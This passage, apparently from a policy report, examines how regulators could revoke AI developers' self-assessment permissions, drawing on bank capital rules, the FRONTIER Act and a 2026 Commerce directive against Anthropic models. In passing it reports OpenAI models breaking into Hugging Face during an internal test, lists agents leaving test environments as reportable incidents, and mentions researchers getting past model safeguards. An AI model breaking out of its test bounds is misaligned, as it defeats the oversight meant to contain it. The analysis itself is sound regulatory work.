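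| Presumption of a higher risk level | Safeguards that may be unnecessary | Days if the safeguards exist, months if not | The developer adds filters and tightens security | The developer can't add safeguards to other people's copies |
| Restricted access or internal use | Lost customers and lost benefits | Hours to days | Only vetted users, or only staff, keep access | No effect on existing copies |
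| Suspension | All of the model's revenue and benefits | Hours | The developer switches the model off | Other people's copies keep running |

An outside assessment is the only one of the four that produces new knowledge about the risk. It takes the developer's time as well as the assessors', and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it may slow or displace other work. They suggest standard contracts and a company employee who handles the assessors' requests. They also argue that agreeing on access in advance would let outsiders respond faster after an incident. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. An assessor who already works inside the company and knows its systems would be the closest AI equivalent of the monthly formula figure, though the assessor would still give a judgement rather than a calculation.

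A presumption works more like the formula itself. Suppose a regulator sorts biological risk into four levels and attaches safeguards to each. A developer with permission has rated its model at level 2. When it loses the permission, it must treat the model as level 3, which means stricter filters and checks on who can use the model for laboratory planning. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. Innocent users bear part of the burden. If the service has 10 million conversations a day and the stricter filter wrongly blocks one in 2,000, 5,000 harmless conversations will be blocked daily.

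The regulator must write the levels and safeguards itself. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all let developers define their own thresholds or tiers, so a presumption based on these would let each developer write its own fallback. A presumption also needs safeguards that are known to work. Some exist for biological misuse, but there is much less agreement on what would contain a model that might act against its developer's wishes.

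Restricting access limits how many people can misuse a model but does little about dangers that arise inside the company. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so limiting them to internal use would not have prevented the break-in. For automated research and loss of control, the regulator may instead need to limit what the developer's own staff and agents can do with the model, without restricting ordinary customers.

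Suspending a model is the simplest order to write, but it is too severe for most faults. If a model earns $20 billion a year, switching it off for 30 days costs the developer about $1.6 billion in revenue, and customers lose a tool they may depend on. A regulator would rarely do that over a fault such as a badly worded survey. The FRONTIER Act reserves government intervention for models that present an imminent catastrophic risk, an approach the Foundation for American Innovation praises for leaving assessment to specialists. But the bill has no fallback for a developer whose assessment has become unreliable but whose model is not known to be dangerous.

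For biological weapons and cyberattacks, a presumption is probably the best default, since it takes effect quickly and doesn't depend on anyone's spare capacity. The developer could then use an outside assessment to show that the stricter safeguards are unnecessary. For the other two domains, limits on internal use would have to provide more of the protection until better safeguards exist.

### Weights that nobody can recall

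All four fallbacks fail for a model whose weights are already public. The developer can stop offering its own version, but thousands of people may have copies, and they can remove the safeguards. The developer also can't see what they do. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that incident reporting has the same gap, because a developer can't observe incidents involving copies it doesn't run.

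A regulator could still tell the companies that host such a model for others what outsiders have found, and ask them to add filters. Beyond that, it has to rely on protections that work wherever an attack comes from. The second half of Anthropic's framework covers these protections, which include disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure. Anthropic warns that they take years to build.

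A developer without permission to rely on its own assessments in a domain should not publish a model's weights until outsiders have assessed the model in that domain. The regulator would also have to review any published model whose assessment relied on the failed method, so that if the model is more dangerous than the developer thought, hospitals, laboratories and network owners at least know what to prepare for.

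### When the outside assessor is slow

A fallback that depends on outside assessors may stop working when several developers need it at once, because assessors have limited time. The formula for trading desks doesn't have this problem, since calculating it for one desk doesn't slow down the calculation for another.

Suppose a government agency has five teams, and each takes six weeks to assess one risk domain of one model. The agency can complete about 43 assessments a year, and routine work accounts for 30. One developer then loses permission in all four domains. It launches a new model every two months, which adds 24 assessments a year. The agency now receives 54 requests a year and can't complete about 11 of them. After a year, a new request waits roughly 13 weeks before anyone starts on it. The developer has lost only the right to rely on its own assessment, but in practice the backlog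 also pauses its launches, even though nobody decided to impose a pause.

It would be worse if a new prompting method showed that every developer's biological tests were unreliable. If there were five developers, revoking all their biology permissions would add 30 assessments a year, and careful developers would wait in the same queue as careless ones.

A deadline would prevent an indefinite wait, but its effect depends on what happens when the agency misses it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend precautions but not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

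Khan thinks the plan's soundness depends on this deadline rule, because the requirement is weakest when the agency is busiest. A House draft implied funding of roughly $100 million a year. Khan expects a shortage of expert staff rather than computing power, since running tests on a finished model is fairly cheap. If five developers each needed assessments in four domains, $100 million would come to $5 million for each developer in each domain, with nothing left for the agency's other tasks.

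If requests arrived steadily at the invented agency, a 60-day deadline would fail after about ten weeks, because the wait plus the six weeks of work would then exceed 60 days. From then on, the developer that had lost the regulator's trust could release models before anyone outside the company had finished assessing them.

OpenAI's deadline would prevent an agency from holding up a company indefinitely by doing nothing, which would benefit the company's rivals. Khan also accepts that there is value in not putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. Under OpenAI's proposal, the compulsory evaluations would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, which should reduce the number of missed deadlines at first.

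Khan suggests replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. That helps with a temporary backlog, but the agency faces the same choice again when the extension runs out. A presumption of higher risk would be a better default. If the assessors were late, the developer could release the model only with the safeguards for the higher risk level, so the public would not depend on an assessment that had just failed. This wouldn't work for published weights, so developers would still have to wait before publishing them.

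The regulator can also add capacity. Khan questions OpenAI's plan to build a network of certified private assessors. The American government uses private assessors for cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might be ready sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. Khan notes that the number of assessments could still grow quickly if each developer keeps releasing new versions and using more models internally. A developer that loses permission could pay for the extra assessment teams it needs, provided the regulator chooses them.

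Khan warns that if Congress overrode state laws before the federal evaluations were ready, developers would for a time be subject to neither. Similarly, a regulator that granted permissions before it had a working fallback would have nothing to replace them with if it revoked them. It should probably refuse permission in any domain where it couldn't apply the default obligations the next day.

### When losing permission makes things easier

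A permission is worth having only if the fallback is more burdensome. In the trading desk example, the desk needs $30 million under its model and $50 million under the formula, so the permission lowers its requirement by $20 million. If the formula required only $25 million, revoking the permission would leave the bank better off.

This can happen under the British formula for a bank's total trading requirement. Leaving out the surcharge for doubtful desks, which would be zero in this example, the formula is:

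*Total = the smaller of (M + U) and A, plus any amount by which M exceeds F*

Here *M* is the models' requirement for the approved desks, *F* is the formula's requirement for the same desks, *U* is the requirement for all other desks, and *A* is the formula's requirement for all desks together. Suppose *M* is £330 million, *F* is £300 million, *U* is £200 million and *A* is £500 million. *M* + *U* is £530 million, so the smaller of that sum and *A* is £500 million. *M* exceeds *F* by £30 million, and adding this brings the bank's requirement to £530 million. If all its approved desks failed their tests, it would need only £500 million.

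The rules limit this advantage. Besides the ban on leaving desks out to get a lower requirement, a British bank that has found a serious gap in its model must hold extra capital for it, and must keep holding the same amount after the desk moves to the formula.

An AI developer could gain much more from a weak fallback. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model needs strict biological filters. While it has permission to rely on its own assessment, it must install them. It then loses that permission for some other fault. The regulator has 60 days to make its own assessment but misses the deadline. If the rule then allows release without conditions, the developer can leave the filters out, because revocation removed the only assessment that required them.

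The regulator could prevent this with the same rule it would apply to a developer that gives up a permission voluntarily. Like the British bank with a gap in its model, the developer would have to keep any stricter precautions based on its own tests and continue running those tests.

The fallback should not be much more burdensome than an honest self-assessment, or the regulator will hesitate to use it, as bank supervisors did before the trading desk reform.

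### The output floor

A fallback applies only when a supervisor has found a fault. To protect against faults that nobody has found, the Basel Committee added the output floor, which limits how far all of a bank's models together can reduce its requirement:

*Risk-weighted assets = the larger of (total using approved models) and (72.5% × total using formulas only)*

The bank then needs capital equal to at least 8% of that amount, before various additions. The Basel Committee gives an example, which might be in billions of dollars:

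| | With the bank's models | With formulas only |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, class A | 45 | 80 |
| Loans, class B | 5 | 32 |
| Loans, class C (no model) | 12 | 12 |
| Trading | 2 | 4 |
| Operational risk (no model) | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 76 | 140 |

The floor is 72.5% of $140 billion, or $101.5 billion. This is more than $76 billion, so the bank uses the floor. Its basic capital requirement is about $8.1 billion, a third more than the $6.1 billion it would need under its own models.

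The Committee is phasing in the floor. The BIS timetable sets it at 65% in 2026 and 72.5% from January 1, 2028. Until then, supervisors may limit the increase to 25% of what the bank would otherwise have, which would cap the bank in the example at $95 billion.

In 2013, the Basel Committee listed arguments for and against a floor it was considering for trading models. A floor protects against errors in models, makes banks easier to compare, and limits the gain from the most aggressive assumptions. But it may weaken a bank's incentive to improve its models, especially if the floor already sets the bank's requirement.

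The floor can put banks with accurate models at a disadvantage. Suppose two banks both report $76 billion against a formula total of $140 billion. The first bank has an excellent model and its true figure is $76 billion, while the second has a poor model and its true figure is $100 billion. The floor raises both to $101.5 billion. This protects the public from the poor model, but it makes the first bank hold a third more capital than it needs.

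The floor can also push a bank towards risk. Once it applies, an extra loan raises the bank's capital requirement by 72.5% of the formula's figure for that loan, regardless of the estimate from the bank's own model. If the formula treats a very safe loan and a rather risky one alike, both need the same capital, and the risky one probably pays more interest.

### How a floor weakens revocation

Critics also complain that one kind of model can use up the benefit for all the others. Risk.net's *FRTB internal models in fight for survival* reports that credit risk models typically do this, which removes the commercial case for trading models. In the Committee's example, a bank that gave up its trading model would raise its own total from $76 billion to $78 billion. This is still below the floor, so the bank is paying for a trading model that doesn't lower its requirement.

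For the same reason, the supervisor loses much of the effect of revoking a permission:

| Permission the supervisor revokes | Increase without the floor | Increase with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, class A | $35 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Loans, class B | $27 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Trading | $2 billion | None |

The floor already cancels most of the capital savings from the bank's models, so the bank has less to lose if its permission is revoked. This makes revocation easier for the supervisor, and the public already has most of the protection. But it also leaves the bank with little reason to keep a good model for regulatory purposes.

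The Committee chose a single floor for the total over a separate floor for each kind of risk, which gives banks more flexibility, according to Risk.net's *Basel opts for aggregate bank capital output floor*. In the example, separate floors would give $89.9 billion for loans, $2.9 billion for trading and $12 billion for operational risk, or $104.8 billion in all. The bank would need slightly more capital, but its trading model would again lower the total, because losing the model would add $1.1 billion.

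American regulators' 2026 proposals, by contrast, do not apply the 72.5% floor to trading risks that banks may still model, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. A bank's loans then can't reduce the benefit it gets from its trading models, but supervisors have to rely more on the desk tests to catch a bad model.

### What a floor could be for an AI developer

The output floor works because a bank can add its loan, trading and operational risks together in dollars. AI precautions have no common unit, so a regulator can't add a filter to a waiting period or set a floor at 72.5% of the total. Strict precautions against one danger also don't make up for weak ones against another, so an AI floor has to consist of separate minimums.

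**Fixed security measures** are a strong candidate for the minimum that always applies, because anyone who steals a model's weights can undo every safeguard the developer's assessments depend on. Anthropic proposes a compulsory security programme that covers the weights, the computers used for training, and the access of outside partners and employees, along with regular attempts to break in. But the programme would be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", so a developer that underestimated what its model could do might also protect it too weakly. For the programme to serve as a minimum, at least part of it must stay the same whatever the developer concludes, such as a yearly break-in test by outsiders and a complete record of who can reach the weights.

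**Incident reporting** is a small burden and gives the regulator much of the information it needs to decide on revocation. Anthropic's framework sets a deadline of 15 days after discovery. Defining an incident is harder. Khan cites a 2022 American law on cyberattacks, under which officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report four years later. A regulator could start with a short list of clear-cut events, such as a safeguard that was off for more than a day or an agent that left its test environment, and add to it later.

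The FRONTIER Act would require every developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks before or when releasing it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This sets a minimum for disclosure, but a developer could meet it and still take few precautions.

**Outside tests** would help most if they continued while the developer had permission. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. As a minimum, these evaluators could test a sample of the developer's claims, which would keep them ready to take over the whole assessment if the permission were revoked. If outsiders repeated every test before every release, however, the regulator would no longer be relying on the developer, and the permission would not reduce anyone's work.

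**A limit on how far an assessment can lower the risk level** comes closest to the output floor. The regulator would give each model a presumed level in each domain, based on something simple such as a standard set of tests. The developer could then argue for a lower level, but only one step lower:

*Level that applies = the higher of (developer's level) and (presumed level − 1)*

| Risk domain | Presumed level | Developer's level | Level that applies |
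|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cyberattack | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Even if the developer's biological assessment were badly wrong, the model would still have level 3 safeguards. If the regulator revoked that permission, the model would move to level 4. Without the limit, it would have to move up three levels at once, which would be much more disruptive. Because each domain has its own limit, a good result in one can't make up for a bad result in another.

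The limit has the same drawback as the output floor. A developer with excellent evidence for level 1 would still have to follow level 3, and would have little reason to find out whether level 1 or level 2 was right. The regulator could allow a second step down if an outside body independently reached the same conclusion. It would also have to design the levels carefully, because a limit of one step could still allow a catastrophe if moving from level 3 to level 2 meant opening the model to everyone. A mistake of one level might not matter much if the move only removed one filter.

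## Notice, hearing and appeal

A regulator might revoke a permission by mistake, or because politicians dislike the company, so the developer needs to see the evidence and answer it before someone impartial. But if people are already using a model to break into hospital networks, the regulator may have to act within hours, before anyone could arrange a hearing. Legislators usually let officials act first in an emergency and require them to justify the decision soon afterwards.

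### The general rules in America and Europe

In the United States, the default rule is section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, part of the law on how federal agencies make decisions. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify the action, and a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The law defines a licence so broadly that a federal agency's permission for a developer to assess its own risks would probably count.

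If a developer ran its biological tests badly, the agency would have to tell it what was wrong and let it repeat them before starting proceedings. The agency could start proceedings at once if the developer's staff had faked the results or a broken filter was exposing the public to danger.

Section 558(c) could also keep a doubtful permission in force past its end date. If a firm applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity, the licence stays in force until the agency decides. To prevent this, Congress would need to write an exception into the law that created the permission.

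European banks have a similar right to comment before the European Central Bank makes a supervisory decision. The ECB can rely only on objections the bank has had a chance to answer, according to Better Regulation's *Article 22 Due process for adopting supervisory decisions* (2013). If it must act urgently to prevent significant damage to the financial system, the ECB can make a provisional decision and hear the bank as soon as possible afterwards. Banks also need to know the reasons for a decision against them, and the Central Bank of Ireland's *Model approval* (2022) promises applicants a written decision on their internal models with full reasons.

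A bank that disagrees with an ECB decision has one month to ask the Administrative Board of Review, a panel of five experts from outside the ECB's staff, to review it. The board gives an opinion within two months. The ECB must consider the opinion but can then make the same decision again. The bank can also sue in the EU courts. Neither step automatically suspends the decision, so a bank that loses permission for a model normally uses the formula while it challenges the decision.

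### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without an export licence. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

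Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic found a report that it believed was behind the order, and thought the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5. Anthropic may therefore have had some informal warning.

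Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on June 26. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30 after a review. Anthropic added a filter against attempts to exploit software flaws and gradually restored access, according to *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026).

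The directive worked quickly, which would have mattered a great deal if the danger was as serious as officials feared. But most customers lost both models for at least 18 days, and outsiders could not judge whether this was justified because Commerce did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly sends similar private letters about chip exports to China, but had never issued one this broad.

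The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce cited its power over emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep American products from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that such cases are hard to win because courts give the government considerable leeway on national security. The main export control statute also exempts most decisions under it from section 558(c) and from the usual form of court review.

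Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government applied export controls selectively to a company it disliked. A real worry about hacking would also explain the order, so the timing does not prove a political motive. The motive would have been much clearer if Commerce had tried the same technique on rival models and published the results.

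Governments can also restrict a model by asking its developer to limit the release, and a developer that agrees has no decision to appeal. According to Mayer Brown, on the day of the partial exemption another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request.

In an article summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

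### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill on licensed verifiers, would create such a process for models that present an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that finds such a risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, though the Secretary could also act without a referral.

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally notify the developer, hear its side and let it fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can issue the order first but must explain why in writing and promptly offer a chance to fix the problem. The table shows the timetable if the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing.

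| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has already replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it for up to 90 more days |

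A developer can shorten this period by applying sooner. If it applies on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, on day 38 at the latest.

The Secretary cannot issue a final order while a hearing request is undecided, or repeat a provisional order on essentially the same facts. Officials therefore can't keep a model switched off by delaying the hearing. But if they miss their deadline, the developer can put the model back into use on day 45, even if the danger is real.

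A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, officials must apply them to the developer's case. Every order must state what would end it and describe any correction that could remove the danger. The developer can at any time ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. In June, by contrast, Just Security was still asking Commerce to explain what Anthropic had to do.

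### Hearings and courts under the bill

Under section 8(j), the Secretary must give the developer all the information the order is based on and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define this phrase, which could mean much less than proof that a catastrophe is likely. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order decides whether it was right. A decision by a hearing officer from another agency would be more convincing.

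Section 8(k) bars court review until there is a final order, except for constitutional claims. If the Secretary suspends a model for 45 days and then drops the matter, the developer may never get an ordinary court to review the decision. A suspension of that length would cost the developer of a model earning $20 billion a year about $2.5 billion in revenue.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order remains in force unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge would therefore ask whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for the order, rather than decide independently how dangerous the model was. This limited review is probably sensible for technical questions, but it makes the first hearing more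 important, as the developer's best chance to dispute the tests.

The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million a day for each violation. The model in the example earns about $55 million a day, so its developer might be willing to pay, but anyone who wilfully breaks an order also faces up to 10 years in prison.

The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction imposed for that reason. But the bill might not have prevented the June directive, because Commerce based it partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Officials could give a similar reason and argue that the bill's limit didn't apply.

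### Anthropic's proposed limits

Anthropic offers several ways to limit an agency's power in its June framework, which legislators could combine.

The law could require the agency to sue for a penalty or restriction instead of imposing it. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under the House bill, the developer has to start the lawsuit, and the order stays in force if nobody does. Under Anthropic's version, the government has to persuade a judge, which protects developers better but takes longer if courts are busy.

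A closed list of violations would stop officials from inventing a reason to punish a company. But the agency could act on a danger only if the developer or its evaluator had found it. For example, if a rival company showed the agency a serious way around a model's safeguards, the agency could not act on that alone. A better list would also include dangerous techniques that government testers had reproduced.

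Anthropic also proposes that the agency hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and that developers be able to challenge its decisions quickly in court. In a case like the one in June, the agency would have to try the technique on comparable models from other companies. If it worked on those too, the agency would have to restrict all the models or explain why it treated them differently. Testing could take days, so in an emergency the agency might reasonably restrict the first model while it tested the others.

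Anthropic would benefit from all these limits, and the June dispute gave it an obvious reason to want them. But they would also protect its competitors, and a company that an administration favours today may be unpopular with the next.

### How much evidence a regulator should need

A regulator with weak evidence has to compare the cost of two mistakes. Let *C* be the cost of revoking a sound permission, and *H* the harm that revocation would prevent if the assessment were wrong. Revocation is worthwhile on average when:

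*chance that the assessment is wrong > C ÷ (C + H)*

Suppose a faulty biological assessment would cause an average of $200 million in harm over the next month, and stricter filters would prevent it at a cost of $10 million. The regulator should require the filters if the chance of a fault is above about 5%. If it instead switches off a model that earns $1.6 billion a month, and counts all that revenue as a cost, the chance has to be above 89%. Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the gap is large enough to justify a much lower standard of proof for moving a developer to default obligations than for switching off its model.

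The same difference suggests who should bear the burden of proof. A developer gets a self-assessment permission by showing that its method is reliable, so it seems fair to make the developer show this again once outsiders have raised a serious doubt. The government should have to prove the danger to justify an order to switch off a model. But if it also had to prove an assessment wrong before revoking a permission, it might never succeed with claims about rare catastrophes, and developers would have little reason to fear revocation.

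### Secret evidence

A developer can't correct a mistake in evidence it hasn't seen. But the government may have good reasons to keep evidence secret, such as protecting an informant or preventing criminals from learning how to misuse a model. The House bill lets the Secretary redact published orders for security reasons, but its hearing rule gives the developer everything the Secretary relied on, with no exception for classified material. Officials might therefore leave their best evidence out of a case, or not bring the case at all.

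Regulators could often disclose a technical finding without revealing its source. If an intelligence agency learns that foreign hackers have a prompt that defeats a model's filters, the developer needs the prompt but not the name of the person who supplied it. Withholding the prompt would also delay the repair. If even the prompt would reveal the source, a lawyer with security clearance could see the evidence and challenge it on the developer's behalf, though the lawyer might not understand the technical details without the company's help.

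Secrecy also makes revocation easier to misuse. An official who wants to punish a company can say the evidence is classified, and the public can't tell this pretext from a genuine case. A judge or an independent technical panel should therefore always see the full evidence, even if the developer sees only part of it.

### Whether an appeal suspends the decision

If every appeal automatically suspended a revocation, any developer with good lawyers would appeal. A developer that releases a model every two months could release four more under the disputed permission during a nine-month case. If the revocation was justified, the regulator would win only after the most important decisions had been made.

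If a revocation always stayed in force during an appeal, a developer that was right would still be subject to it for nine months. Developers might be able to tolerate default obligations such as extra filters for that long, but a small company whose only model was switched off could go bankrupt before it won, so officials might be able to ruin it with a case they expected to lose.

The ECB's rules and the House bill both leave the decision in force unless someone suspends it. For AI, the court could decide on a suspension within days and make it conditional on protecting the public. For example, the court could let the developer keep selling access to a model through its own website, since the developer could cut off that access if it lost the appeal, but forbid it to publish the weights.

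## Whether the threat of revocation deters optimistic assessments

A developer that could lose its permission over a bad assessment has a reason to be honest, but the reason may be too weak. Understating a risk pays when:

*gain from understating > chance of detection × chance of revocation after detection × value of the permission lost*

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $20 million by understating a model's biological risk and launching early. Its permission has five years left and saves it $30 million a year compared with the default obligations, even when it assesses risks honestly. Losing the permission now would therefore cost it $150 million.

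| Situation | Expected loss | Does understating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders detect 40% of errors, and the regulator revokes in half of those cases | 0.4 × 0.5 × $150 million = $30 million | No |
| Outsiders detect only 20% | 0.2 × 0.5 × $150 million = $15 million | Yes |
| Outsiders detect 40%, but only after three years, when two years of the permission remain | 0.4 × 0.5 × $60 million = $12 million | Yes |
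| The default obligations are harsher, so the permission is worth $300 million | 0.4 × 0.5 × $300 million = $60 million | No |
| The default obligations are so harsh that the regulator revokes in only a tenth of cases | 0.4 × 0.1 × $300 million = $12 million | Yes |

The threat of revocation deters firms least when an honest assessment would show the most risk. If an honest model of a trading desk would require $50 million of capital, the same as the formula, the bank can report $30 million and hold $20 million less capital until the supervisor catches it. The desk then goes back to the formula, which requires what the bank should have held anyway. Similarly, if a developer's honest assessment of loss of control would call for precautions as strict as the default obligations, the developer loses nothing from revocation alone. To deter that developer, the regulator needs to fine firms that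 mislead it or impose a stricter fallback on them.

### Letting banks name their own limit

In the 1990s, economists at the Federal Reserve designed a scheme called precommitment, in which a penalty was supposed to make banks honest without anyone having to approve their models. Under the scheme, described in the Federal Reserve's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), a bank would name the capital it wanted to hold against trading losses over a period of perhaps three or six months. If its losses exceeded that amount, it would pay a penalty that grew with the excess.

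Each extra dollar of capital costs the bank something to hold, but saves it the penalty on a dollar of loss whenever losses go past the limit. In a simple version, the bank adds capital until:

*chance that losses exceed the limit = cost of holding a dollar of capital ÷ penalty per dollar of excess loss*

If holding a dollar of capital costs a bank one cent a quarter, a penalty of $1 for each dollar of excess loss leads the bank to accept a 1% chance of exceeding its limit. If the bank expects the regulator to waive the penalty half the time, the expected penalty falls to 50 cents and the bank accepts a 2% chance. The Federal Reserve therefore wanted banks to be reasonably certain that they would pay. It would keep the right to suspend penalties after extreme price movements across the economy, but not just because a penalty would be very costly to one bank.

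Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, analysed the scheme for a bank with government-insured deposits. If the insurance premium doesn't depend on risk, the bank's owners keep the profits from risky trading while the insurer bears the worst losses. Kupiec and O'Brien derived conditions under which the penalty removes the resulting incentive to take risks. But the regulator can't collect a penalty from an insolvent bank, so the threat does less to deter the risks that matter most, those that could bankrupt the bank. The Federal Reserve saw the same problem and asked whether to limit the scheme to banks with adequate capital.

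A regulator could try precommitment on the parts of an AI assessment that outsiders can measure. For example, a developer could commit to letting no more than one attack in 1,000 past its safeguards, and pay a penalty if testers found a higher rate. Precommitment would work badly for a catastrophe, because the right penalty might exceed everything the developer owned, and revoking a permission would have no effect on a company that no longer existed.

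### A penalty that only corrects the error

The capital increases in the traffic-light system deter understatement less than they appear to. Suppose a bank understates all its risk figures by 20%, and its daily results follow a bell curve. In the first year, it holds a fifth less capital than honest figures would require. It should expect about eight exceptions that year, which raise its multiplier by 25%. If it keeps understating by the same amount, it then holds 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.00 times the honest requirement. If it instead returns to honest figures, it is penalized for reforming, because it must hold up to 25% too much capital until the old exceptions drop out of the count.

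A bank that understates its risk by half gains even more. It should expect about 30 exceptions, but the multiplier can rise by only a third, so even after the maximum increase the bank holds two-thirds of the capital that accurate reporting would require. Once the multiplier reaches its maximum, only closer scrutiny and the threat of losing permission to use its model can deter the bank. *Evaluation of the Basel VaR-based market risk charge* also argues that the penalty is too weak to reward banks for choosing reliable models.

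### Choosing the convenient model

A bank can understate its risk without falsifying anything by building several defensible models and submitting the one that gives the lowest figure. The supervisor doesn't see the models the bank rejected. Colliard (2019), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, calls this a "hidden model" problem.

In his theory, a supervisor can discourage biased models by auditing them, but audits are expensive. The supervisor can spend less on audits if it makes capital requirements respond less to reported risk. For example, if a reassuring report lowers the requirement by $10 million instead of $20 million, the bank gains half as much from a biased model, and the supervisor can deter it with half the chance of detection.

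Colliard also warns that a national supervisor may tolerate biased models if it wants lower capital requirements than the international rules set. AI regulators could have a similar motive, since a government that wants its developers to stay ahead of foreign ones may not look hard for optimism in their assessments.

In a 2015 draft of the same work, Colliard found that a supervisor could also discipline banks by penalising those that reported low risk and then suffered abnormal losses. A bank with an optimistic model is more likely to be penalised, so the threat mostly affects the banks it is meant for. But he adds that the method needs changing when the uncertainty concerns very rare, extreme losses. AI catastrophes are an extreme case, because the loss that would expose a bad assessment may happen only once.

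A floor reduces what a bank can gain by understating its risk, which should make honesty easier to enforce. However, Colliard's *Rational blinders*, an earlier version of the theory, argues that banks held back by a floor or a leverage ratio lend less, which raises interest rates, makes lending more profitable for other banks, and gives those banks more reason to adopt optimistic models. Something similar could happen if a minimum precaution slowed some AI developers and sent their customers to rivals it did not hold back. A separate minimum in each risk domain would still limit how far those rivals could reduce their precautions.

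### Banks that overstated their risk

The earliest evidence suggests that banks' risk estimates were too cautious. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) compared daily value-at-risk with trading results at six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Losses exceeded value-at-risk on less than 0.5% of days, compared with the 1% expected from accurate models. At four of the banks, average value-at-risk ranged from 1.6 times to more than three times the loss it was supposed to predict.

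Canadian banks were even more cautious. Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at the country's six largest banks and found two exceptions, where accurate models would have produced about 74. They estimate that the banks overstated their risk by 19–79%, and attribute this partly to extreme caution and partly to the banks underestimating how much gains in one business offset losses in another.

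Manganelli, an economist at the European Central Bank, suggests in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (2001) that banks may also have been cautious because supervisors punish them for too many exceptions but not for too few. This would be evidence of deterrence, but the studies of cautious banks didn't compare banks facing different penalties, so they can't show how much of the caution the penalties explain.

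High value-at-risk estimates also didn't mean the models were good. Almost all the American exceptions came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. Some losses far exceeded value-at-risk. A simple forecast based only on each bank's past trading results tracked changes in volatility better than the banks' models, and would have required less capital on average.

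### Banks that understated their risk

Banks became less cautious when they were short of capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013 to test whether a bank that started a quarter with less capital of its own had more exceptions during it. An accurate model should produce exceptions on 1% of days however much capital the bank has.

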